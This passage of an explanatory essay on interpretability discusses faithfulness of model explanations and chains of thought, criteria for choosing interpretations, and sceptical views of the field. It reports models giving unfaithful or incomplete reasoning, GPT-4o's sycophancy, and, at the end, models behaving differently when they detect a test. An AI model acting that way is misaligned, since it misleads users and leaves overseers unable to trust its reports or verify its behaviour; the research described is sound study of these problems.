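A researcher could tell these networks apart by experiment. A network that carries must record the carried 1 somewhere, and if she changed it to 0, the answer should become 75. The other network has no carried 1 to change, but if she altered its path for the last digit to indicate 6, the answer should become 86. If a model produced an explanation that described carrying digits but behaved like the second network, the explanation would be false as a description of how the model works, even if it taught arithmetic well.

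ByteByteGo explains the mismatch by saying that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but developed its own way of doing it during training. This is plausible. The newsletter also claims that the model has no access to its own algorithms, but a mismatch about addition can't establish that. A model that misdescribes one process might still report another correctly, so researchers would have to check each kind of report separately.

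Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model reads it while producing later tokens. To test whether it does, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, it may not have depended on that step, or the model may have corrected the mistake without saying so.

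Other researchers look for contradictions. Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Loire and when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Danube, and gives plausible reasons each time. At least one set of reasons is wrong, and something other than the stated reasons probably led to "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without the misleading hints that earlier studies had planted. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

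*Lie to Me* reports a similar finding for three such models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. The study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user, and newer models may behave differently. It also mentions that a model can seem faithful but leave out an important factor. A bank's model might truthfully write that an applicant's income was low and never mention that her postcode also counted against her.

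Most of these experiments compare a model's outputs with each other. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of outputs rather than the model's internal workings. Inconsistent outputs can still refute a model's account, as with the two rivers, but consistent outputs give it less support, because a model that always added along parallel paths and whose explanations always described carrying digits would also be consistent.

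### Choosing among interpretations that pass

The searches of very small networks found that several interpretations can pass the same tests. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose choosing among them using criteria from the philosophy of science. They distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are whatever researchers prize in an explanation. An explanation must first meet their four requirements for mechanistic interpretability, one of which is that some observation could show it to be false. The virtues then help researchers choose among the explanations that meet all four.

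| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the data used to find it probable |
| Fruitfulness | It also makes new data probable |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions and rules out many possible observations |
| Co-explanation | It predicts several observations together better than one would by treating each separately |
| Simplicity | It posits few things, or has a short description |
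| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it would make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They define most of these mathematically. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all texts. A researcher who explains them separately gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both are active on a given text. Another researcher thinks a single feature drives both neurons, so she gives a probability of 0.5. If both are active, her explanation has a co-explanation of log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit, while the separate explanations have none.

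Ayonrinde and Jaburi test whether an explanation is hard to vary by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy and asking whether a small change could increase the result. Someone might protect the label "cat detector" for neuron A by adding "and French bulldogs". If the addition takes 12 bits to state and improves the fit by only 5 bits, the result falls by 7 and the addition isn't worth making. This measure penalizes the habit of explaining away every surprise, which made the hermeneutic circle vicious.

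Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Current methods do poorly on some other virtues. For example, researchers who find one circuit after another seldom look for principles that connect them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wonder whether counting and sorting all of a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle without studying how beetles evolved.

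They are more hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee about its accuracy. If the scores in the cat-and-dog network go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, one could verify the network's behaviour by checking all 10,201 combinations. Someone who understands why its output depends on 3*e* − 4*s* can verify it in a few lines of algebra. A more faithful explanation makes the proof shorter or the guarantee stronger, while a poor one may give a guarantee too weak to be useful. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

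One objection is that virtues such as simplicity may reflect the reader's convenience. People prefer short explanations because they are easier to remember and check, but that is no reason to expect the correct explanation of a trained network to be short. The rule about 3*e* and 4*s* is simpler than an account of neurons A and B, but the network doesn't compute its output in that single step. An explanation's simplicity also depends on the language it is written in. In English, "cat" is one short word, but describing the condition that actually activates neuron A takes a whole phrase.

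Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly accept this. They note that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. Their distinction between virtues and values also gives them an answer in principle, since a kind of simplicity that only helped readers wouldn't count as a virtue. But it is hard to find out which kinds of simplicity do more than help readers.

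Sparse autoencoders favour explanations in which few features are active, which is one kind of simplicity. In the experiment with artificial features, three of the four types missed more than 90% of the true features in the more realistic setting. The fourth, which strictly limited the number of active features, recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common but only 43% when some were rare. A preference for few active features can therefore help find the true features or mislead, depending on the conditions. More tests on systems with known mechanisms could show which measures of simplicity are reliable and when. Fruitfulness depends less on the reader's taste, because predictions about new cases can turn out to be false.

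### The sceptical case

Some people doubt that this research is worth pursuing at all. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University set out the objections he often hears and replied to them. He strongly supports the field, so the sceptics might put their case more forcefully than he does.

One objection is that the best models will always be too complex to interpret, because a faithful explanation grows with the model until it is useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be easier than biology, and biologists aren't discouraged. Researchers can inspect and alter every weight in a network, and biologists have no comparable access to a brain. But people designed the training procedure, not the weights it produced, and access to the weights doesn't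 make a faithful explanation any shorter. The comparison with biology better supports the modest aim of explaining parts of a model, since biologists have explained many organs without a complete account of any animal.

Other sceptics think engineers need results more than understanding. Potts answers that structural engineers rely on models of wind, and that theories that identify causes eventually lead to new techniques. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has improved nothing. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to design one that beat its competitors. Potts counts informal studies of how networks learn and behave as interpretability too. This broad definition makes his claim easier to defend, but doesn't show that labelled features or circuits have been useful.

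A related objection draws on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to lead to systems built on human knowledge. He cites researchers who studied how language models track word order and found better ways to do it, which helped models handle much longer texts.

Potts concedes most to the objection that interpretability hasn't made AI safer. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed this by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody foresaw the problem or found the fix by studying the model's circuits. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest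 in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail as the stakes rise.

Many checks on an interpretation work by changing a model and watching what it does. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a researcher may be unable to confirm what a feature does in ordinary use, which is when she most needs to know. She could first test her method on models trained to behave differently under observation, whose trainers already know the right answer. Success would give her some reason to trust the method on a model whose behaviour nobody had planned.
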